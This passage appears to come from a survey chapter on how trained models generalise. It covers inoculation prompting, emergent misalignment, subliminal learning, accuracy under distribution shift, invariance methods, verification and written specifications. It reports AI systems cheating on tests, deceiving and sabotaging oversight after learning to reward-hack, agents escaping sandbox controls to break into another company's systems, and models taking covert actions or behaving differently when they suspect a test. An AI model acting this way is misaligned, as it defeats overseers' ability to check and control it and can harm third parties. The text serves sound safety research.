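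Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in four settings, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the proposed mechanism less well. They trained a Qwen base model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. None of their instructions made the model cheat before this training, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. Inoculation still worked, and with two of the four instructions the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, although every training example was a cheat.

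The method also worked against a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was favourable and all the others were not, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience restored most of the lost accuracy. Like retraining a classifier's last layer, this method requires someone to know what the shortcut is. Small changes in wording can also matter. When the model was learning to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

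Inoculation may hide a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the context of the training data. Mixing in harmless examples, or fine-tuning on them afterwards, can leave similar hidden misalignment. In one experiment, even a model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the original inoculation prompt was present. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring the behaviour back are those that produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does. A model can therefore pass every test with ordinary prompts and still misbehave when given a prompt that looks quite different from the inoculation prompt.

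### Learning to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking is specification gaming that earns a reward, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise do the task. The cheating results from a flawed score, but if it also changes how the model behaves outside coding, that change is a by-product that the score didn't measure.

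Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it deceived more, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in production-like reinforcement learning could lead to wider misalignment, and *Conditional misalignment* notes that inoculation prompting substantially reduced this misalignment.

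*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both results in a simpler training environment that anyone can use. Across four or five runs per setting, reward hacking increased misalignment on the paper's tests. Inoculation prompting reduced the increase, as did using tasks that were harder to cheat on. The paper also tested whether the inoculation instruction could be replaced by first training the model on made-up documents meant to give it a suitable belief about reward hacking. The model's behaviour in tests suggested that it had adopted the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how training on cheating will affect it.

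An incident in July 2026 raised the same concern outside a controlled experiment. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical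 findings, says that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. OpenAI plans remedies that include changes to pre-training and reinforcement learning. Rewarded cheating on narrow tasks may have spread into this wider behaviour, but that is conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without the cheating.

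### Traits hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reader can usually see what is wrong with the training data, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chooses cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through computer code and written reasoning.

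The effect has a condition in the original experiments, which is that teacher and student start from the same model. A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\delta$, and let $J$ contain the slopes of the outputs on some input with respect to the weights. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the student's weights by $2\eta J^\top J\delta$, and the overlap of this change with the teacher's is

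$$\delta \cdot (2\eta J^\top J\,\delta) = 2\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$$

which is never negative. Whatever the input, imitating the teacher cannot move the student's weights against the teacher's change, and usually moves them partly along it.

In a linear network with two weights, a teacher and a student might both start at (1, 1), with training then moving the teacher to (2, 1). The trait is the output on the input (1, 0), which is now 2 for the teacher and 1 for the student. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 3. It ends at (1.5, 1.5), so its output on the trait input rises to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's. A student that starts at (0, 4) learns the same answer on (1, 1) but ends at (−0.5, 3.5). Its output on the trait input falls from 0 to −0.5, further from the teacher's 2. Even with a shared start, the calculation doesn't guarantee that every trait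 carries over, because it concerns the overall direction in which the weights move, not the output on a particular question.

Newer evidence suggests that sharing the same starting weights helps but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied base models and found transfer even when the models differed in starting weights, pre-training text, size or architecture. In those cases, something in the data must carry the preference. Researchers have also proposed other explanations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed direction added to its internal activity, and that the student learns that direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. But *Tracing Subliminal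 Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect does not require LoRA.

It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher has a preference for owls, a student that keeps mentioning owls may have acquired that preference or only the concept of owls.

Subliminal learning complicates the study of emergent misalignment, because a model that writes harmful training answers could pass on a trait through details that no reader would notice. Zhang and colleagues added human-written chemistry answers to avoid this problem. Training on those answers still produced broad misalignment, so hidden signals from another model cannot be the only cause.

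## Predicting and shaping behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Developers cannot test a network on every kind of input it might receive, so they would like to predict its behaviour on the rest from the tests they have run. If the predicted behaviour is bad, they can try to change which solution training produces, or to specify directly what the network may do.

### Predicting one accuracy from another

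Average accuracy is the easiest thing to predict. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on data from a different distribution, then rescaled both figures with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the results lay close to a straight line:

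$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Here $A_{\text{in}}$ is held-out accuracy, $A_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy on the unfamiliar data, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of datasets. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5, a model with 90% held-out accuracy should score about 78% on the unfamiliar data, and one with 99% should score about 97%. The table gives the share of the variation between models that the line explained.

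| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Models | Share explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected pictures of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected pictures of the same classes | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated objects | Altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
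| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

This relationship is much more regular than one would expect from the bounds in domain adaptation. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length or the number of examples from the same source, the models moved along the line. Any of these changes that raised held-out accuracy also raised accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

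However, a developer needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar data to find $a$ and $b$. The line can therefore predict how the next model will do only on a change that someone has already measured.

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, for example by measuring how often two networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods. They failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong shortcuts, which is where a developer most needs a warning. The failure disappeared when the researchers tested five of the methods on single categories of picture, which lacked strong shortcuts.

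### Where the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In tumour detection on tissue slides, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed was not the only cause.

In other cases, accuracy outside the training distribution is related to held-out accuracy, but not linearly. Naganuma and colleagues found that successive gains in held-out accuracy brought increasing gains outside the distribution on some datasets and diminishing gains on others. For models trained with Adam on language tasks, the last improvements in held-out accuracy added little to accuracy outside the distribution. In the tabular data that Gardner and colleagues studied, held-out accuracy and the change in label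 frequencies jointly explained 99% of the variation in accuracy outside the distribution, but developers need labels from the new setting to measure that change.

The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed this in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. The region of the world was correlated with the kind of object in the picture, which gave the networks a shortcut, and the researchers had also corrupted many of the training labels. Among networks that fitted every training example, including the corrupted ones, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the unfamiliar images. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, despite the shortcut, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the corrupted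 labels.

A network that memorises a wrong label has to use features other than the intended ones. In a linear classifier, this means putting weight on many features that are irrelevant to the task. Each weight may be too small to matter on familiar inputs, but the effects add up if a change in distribution moves many of these features in a harmful direction. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose the classifier gives each of $n$ irrelevant features a weight of 0.1, no familiar example scores above 5, and the new distribution moves every irrelevant feature by one unit on average in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of one. The average score then falls by $0.1n$. By their theorem, at least 56% of positive scores become negative when $n$ is 60, and more than 99.99% do when $n$ is 100.

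More training data can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of labels are wrong, a training set ten times as large contains ten times as many errors to memorise. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger datasets raised accuracy on held-out data but lowered it outside the training distribution whenever some labels were wrong.

### What an average leaves out

A strong linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can hide a group of inputs for which the relationship reverses. Suppose 40% of the patients at a new hospital resemble those in the training data and 60% do not.

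| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the familiar-looking 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the other 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Average at the new hospital | 73% | 78% |

Model B has the better average in both places, but it is the worse choice for most of the new patients.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of unfamiliar examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark, then used gradient descent to select the examples. For chest X-rays, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 across all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In a benchmark of pictures in different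 artistic styles, the largest subset with a clear reversal made up only 6% of the images.

Because the search looks for reversals, finding one could be an artefact of the method, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples with one group of models and checked them with another. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so the selected images were not just difficult or mislabelled. The selected images also had features in common. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining. In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the straight line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of example, where their preprint had "often". A hospital that picks the model with the best score elsewhere may be picking one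 of the worst for up to 75% of its own patients, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

Measuring accuracy separately for groups of inputs helps only up to a point, because a group's accuracy doesn't determine what the network does with any one input. For example, the ResNet-50 runs tested on ObjectNet had almost equal accuracy but often disagreed on individual pictures.

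An average success rate is even less useful for predicting rare actions. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, its success rate falls by at most 0.001 percentage points, far less than the scatter around any of the lines that Miller and colleagues fitted. The average also counts all mistakes equally, so misreading a postcode lowers it as much as deleting a database.

### More varied examples

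Developers can also try to narrow the range of solutions that training might return, most directly by adding examples on which the intended rule and competing rules give different answers. More examples from the same source rarely distinguish these rules. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on other, more varied data sometimes changed the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as with the wildlife photographs, but sometimes left it unchanged.

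Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training might help if a network's choice of rule depends on how long a description each rule needs. Pre-training on varied data would then supply part of the description of a complex rule, so the network could adopt that rule after fewer examples of the task. This proposal follows from their theory, but their experiments did not test it because they used networks trained from scratch.

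Training on many types of misleading correlation can help a model handle types that were absent from training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models that answer questions about images, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on pictures with misleading correlations, with some types of correlation held out. The more types the models trained on, the better they did on the held-out types. However, their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, possibly because shortcuts had helped them there.

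Developers can also alter existing pictures, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours, to make the network ignore the properties they change. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. It protects the network only against the misleading features that developers happen to remove.

A few exceptions to a shortcut may be enough to retrain a classifier's last layer, but they are too few to show reliably which version of the network is best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several methods for correcting shortcuts on datasets that, with one exception, had only two examples in each rare group. Validation accuracy, which was used to choose between settings, was well above the final test accuracy and was sometimes highest for the wrong settings.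 This happens because a network can easily get two examples right by chance. A network that gets half of a rare group right has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. If a developer tries 20 such networks, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%.

### A penalty for rules that change

Invariance methods use a different kind of information, namely which source each training example came from. They assume that the intended rule holds in every source, or environment, while shortcuts vary in strength. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The practical version, called IRMv1, minimises

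$$\sum_e \left( R_e(f) + \lambda \left| \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f) \right|^2_{w=1} \right)$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the loss of the network's output $f$ in environment $e$. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If the outputs already have the best scale in every environment, the penalty is zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

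Suppose a model must label digits as 1 or −1 in two environments. A digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in both, while its colour does so 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. If we also code shape and colour as 1 or −1, the fixed multiple of colour that minimises squared error across both environments is 0.7, and the best multiple of shape is 0.5.

| Output | Loss in first environment | Loss in second | Derivative in first | Derivative in second |
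|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.37 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects the colour rule because its total loss is 1.02, compared with 1.50 for the shape rule. The outputs based on colour are too small for the first environment and too large for the second, so they incur a penalty of about $0.04\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, the total for colour rises to 1.80, and the shape rule has the lower total. In a new environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the shape rule would still be right 75% of the time.

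Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that invariant risk minimization can fail when there are too few training environments. They analysed data with features whose relation to the label is fixed and $d$ features whose relation to it varies between environments. For linear models with unlimited data, the full version of the method finds the intended rule if there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower loss than the intended rule.

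Adding a second shortcut to the digit example shows this. Suppose each picture also has a mark in the corner that indicates the right label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, independently of colour given the label. The sum of colour and mark is then equally informative in both environments. With the best multiplier, about 0.47, its derivative is zero in both and its total loss is about 0.68. The penalty is therefore zero, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the shape rule preferable. If both shortcuts later reverse, so that each is right only 10% of the time, the sum rule gives the wrong label for 81% of digits and no answer for another 18%.

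A photograph may have thousands of features that vary between places, but few datasets have that many environments. For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictor is nearly optimal under the penalised objective and almost identical to the intended rule on the training distribution, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained network in sufficiently different environments. Like the loss, the penalty is calculated on training inputs, so it doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds that IRMv1 can do worse than ordinary training in new environments, even on very simple problems like those that motivated it.

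Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested such methods on DomainBed, a collection they built of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives. They chose each method's settings, such as $\lambda$, in three ways: by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, by accuracy on training environments left out one at a time, and by accuracy in the test environment itself. A developer could not normally use the third way. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test environments.

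| How the settings were chosen | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The large advantage on Colored MNIST, where the colours are misleading, appears only when the settings are chosen using the test environment. This fits the digit example, where the colour rule has the lower held-out loss, so choosing by held-out loss favours $\lambda = 0$. None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the settings were chosen.

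Later results have been similar. Gardner and colleagues found that some robustness methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tabular data, but partly by lowering accuracy on the familiar data, and that none consistently beat the standard methods. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which aims to improve IRM, also states that methods built on IRM's penalty often fail to outperform well-tuned ordinary training.

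### Models that disagree on purpose

Invariance methods are meant to find the intended rule automatically. Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs, and let a person choose between them. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney et al., 2022) proposes a version of this that penalises models in a set if their outputs respond to the same changes in the input, which pushes the models to use different features from one another.

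The earlier linear network with inputs $(s, 3s)$ and correct output $s$ shows how this works. Its response to each input number is the corresponding weight, so the overlap between two models with weights $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(v_1, v_2)$ is $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$. If no weight can be negative, the only pair of models with zero loss and zero overlap is (1, 0) and (0, 1/3). On the unfamiliar input (1, −3), they output 1 and −1. Gradient descent from zero would have returned a single model that outputs −0.8, with no sign that another answer was possible. With the pair, a person who knows that the right answer is 1 can choose the first model after looking at this one example.

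Where the models disagree on an input, the training data left open how to treat it, and a person's answer supplies the missing information. This approach needs fewer labels than collecting unfamiliar examples at random, because many of those would not distinguish between the rules. A developer can also send such inputs to a person while the system is in use.

Large networks leave many questions open. Just ten independent yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 solutions, so a set of two or even twenty models will miss most of them. If every model in the set shares a fault, as all 100 copies of BERT did on passive sentences, the models will agree on those inputs and nobody will check them. Training models to disagree can also produce irrelevant differences, such as a model that changes its answer because of a few stray pixels. The person checking the disagreements has to know the right answer, which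 is easy for a bird on an unusual background and harder for a long piece of code.

### Proofs over a region

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

The simplest method is to calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units,

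$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

and the output $h_1 - h_2$. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative when $x_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ is between 1 and 2. The sum of the inputs lies between 3 and 5, and so does $h_1$. The difference lies between 0 and 2, and so does $h_2$. The output is therefore at least 3 − 2 = 1 and at most 5 − 0 = 5, which proves the property for the whole region.

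If the region is larger, with $x_1$ between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 2, then $h_1$ lies between 2.5 and 6 and $h_2$ between 0 and 3.5. The lower bound on the output is then −1, so the proof fails. The property still holds, because $x_1$ is never smaller than $x_2$ in this region, so the output is always $2x_2$. The bound is too loose because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, although no single input produces both.

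Cutting the region in two at $x_1 = 3$ solves the problem, because the lower bound is then 0 in each half, which proves that the output is never negative. But halving the range of every pixel in a 28 by 28 image would create $2^{784}$ regions, a number with 237 digits. Verifiers can instead split the problem by whether each hidden unit is on or off, which gives up to $2^n$ cases for $n$ units. They can rule out many cases together, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In practice, verifiers have proved properties of small control networks and of some image classifiers with millions of weights, though the proofs for classifiers usually cover only tiny changes to individual pictures. Nobody has published a proof of a broad behavioural property for a leading language model. Working out from the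 weights what procedure a network follows could make a proof shorter, but researchers have done this completely only for small networks.

Another limit, besides size, is that somebody has to define the region and the property mathematically. Suppose a proof shows that small changes to the pixels of an ordinary seven don't alter the digit reader's answer. It would not cover a barred seven, because the bar changes a whole row of pixels from white to black. A region that allowed every pixel to change that much would also contain all the other digits, so the property would be false. Defining a region that contains exactly the requests an assistant should refuse is even harder.

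### Rules outside the network

Ordinary software can check a network's output before it takes effect. The post office could use a program that blocks letters to nonexistent postcodes, or that sends every parcel above a certain value to a clerk. A company could give an AI agent an account without permission to delete files. These rules do not rely on assumptions about the training distribution, the random seed or the solution that training found.

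Rules enforced by a program can only block what the program can detect. When a network sorts mail, a program can easily check whether a postcode exists, but to detect a letter going to the wrong existing town, it would have to read the address better than the network does. Similarly, a program can check the rule "do not delete files in this folder" because the computer records deletions, but whether an agent has broken the rule "do not mislead the customer" depends on what the customer knows and what is true. An agent may also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each allowed, for example by overwriting a file with an empty one.

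Developers often use a second neural network to recognise harmful outputs that they can't define in code. It can catch many of these outputs, but it also learned from examples and can fail on inputs unlike them. If both networks learned from similar data, they may fail on the same inputs.

An external rule must also work the way its designers think it does, and the controls in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 did not. Such a rule moves the problem from the network's weights to the software around it. People can inspect that software more easily than the weights, but a capable agent may also search it for faults.

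### Written specifications used in training

Programs can't check some kinds of behaviour, so companies describe in ordinary language how a model should act and use that document in training. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers can use such a document to write example answers, to instruct the people or models that grade answers, or to train the model directly on its text.

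However, the network does not run this text as a program, and several readings of a rule may fit the training examples equally well. "Never hide a mistake from the user" and "never hide a mistake when somebody might check" lead to the same behaviour if every training example looks as though somebody might check. A better document can remove ambiguity for the graders, but it alone can't show which reading the network has learned. Similarly, neither the invented documents about reward hacking nor the inoculation prompts reliably prevented misalignment.

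Researchers therefore need to test a model on situations unlike its training examples to find out how widely it follows a specification. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran such tests in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written specification before it acts. Their specification prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

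The training affected behaviour well beyond its own examples. It did not eliminate covert actions, and further attempts to provoke them produced more. At a rate of 0.4%, models would still act covertly in about 4,000 of every million comparable tasks. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because the evaluations were designed to elicit covert actions.

The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking part in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that covert actions were rarer when the models had this awareness, so it may explain some of the improvement. In that case the evaluations were less unfamiliar than they looked, because they matched the training tasks in the one property that separates the two readings of the rule, which is whether the model thinks it is being tested. A better test would be one that the model cannot distinguish from real use, but such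 tests become harder to build as models get better at noticing the difference.
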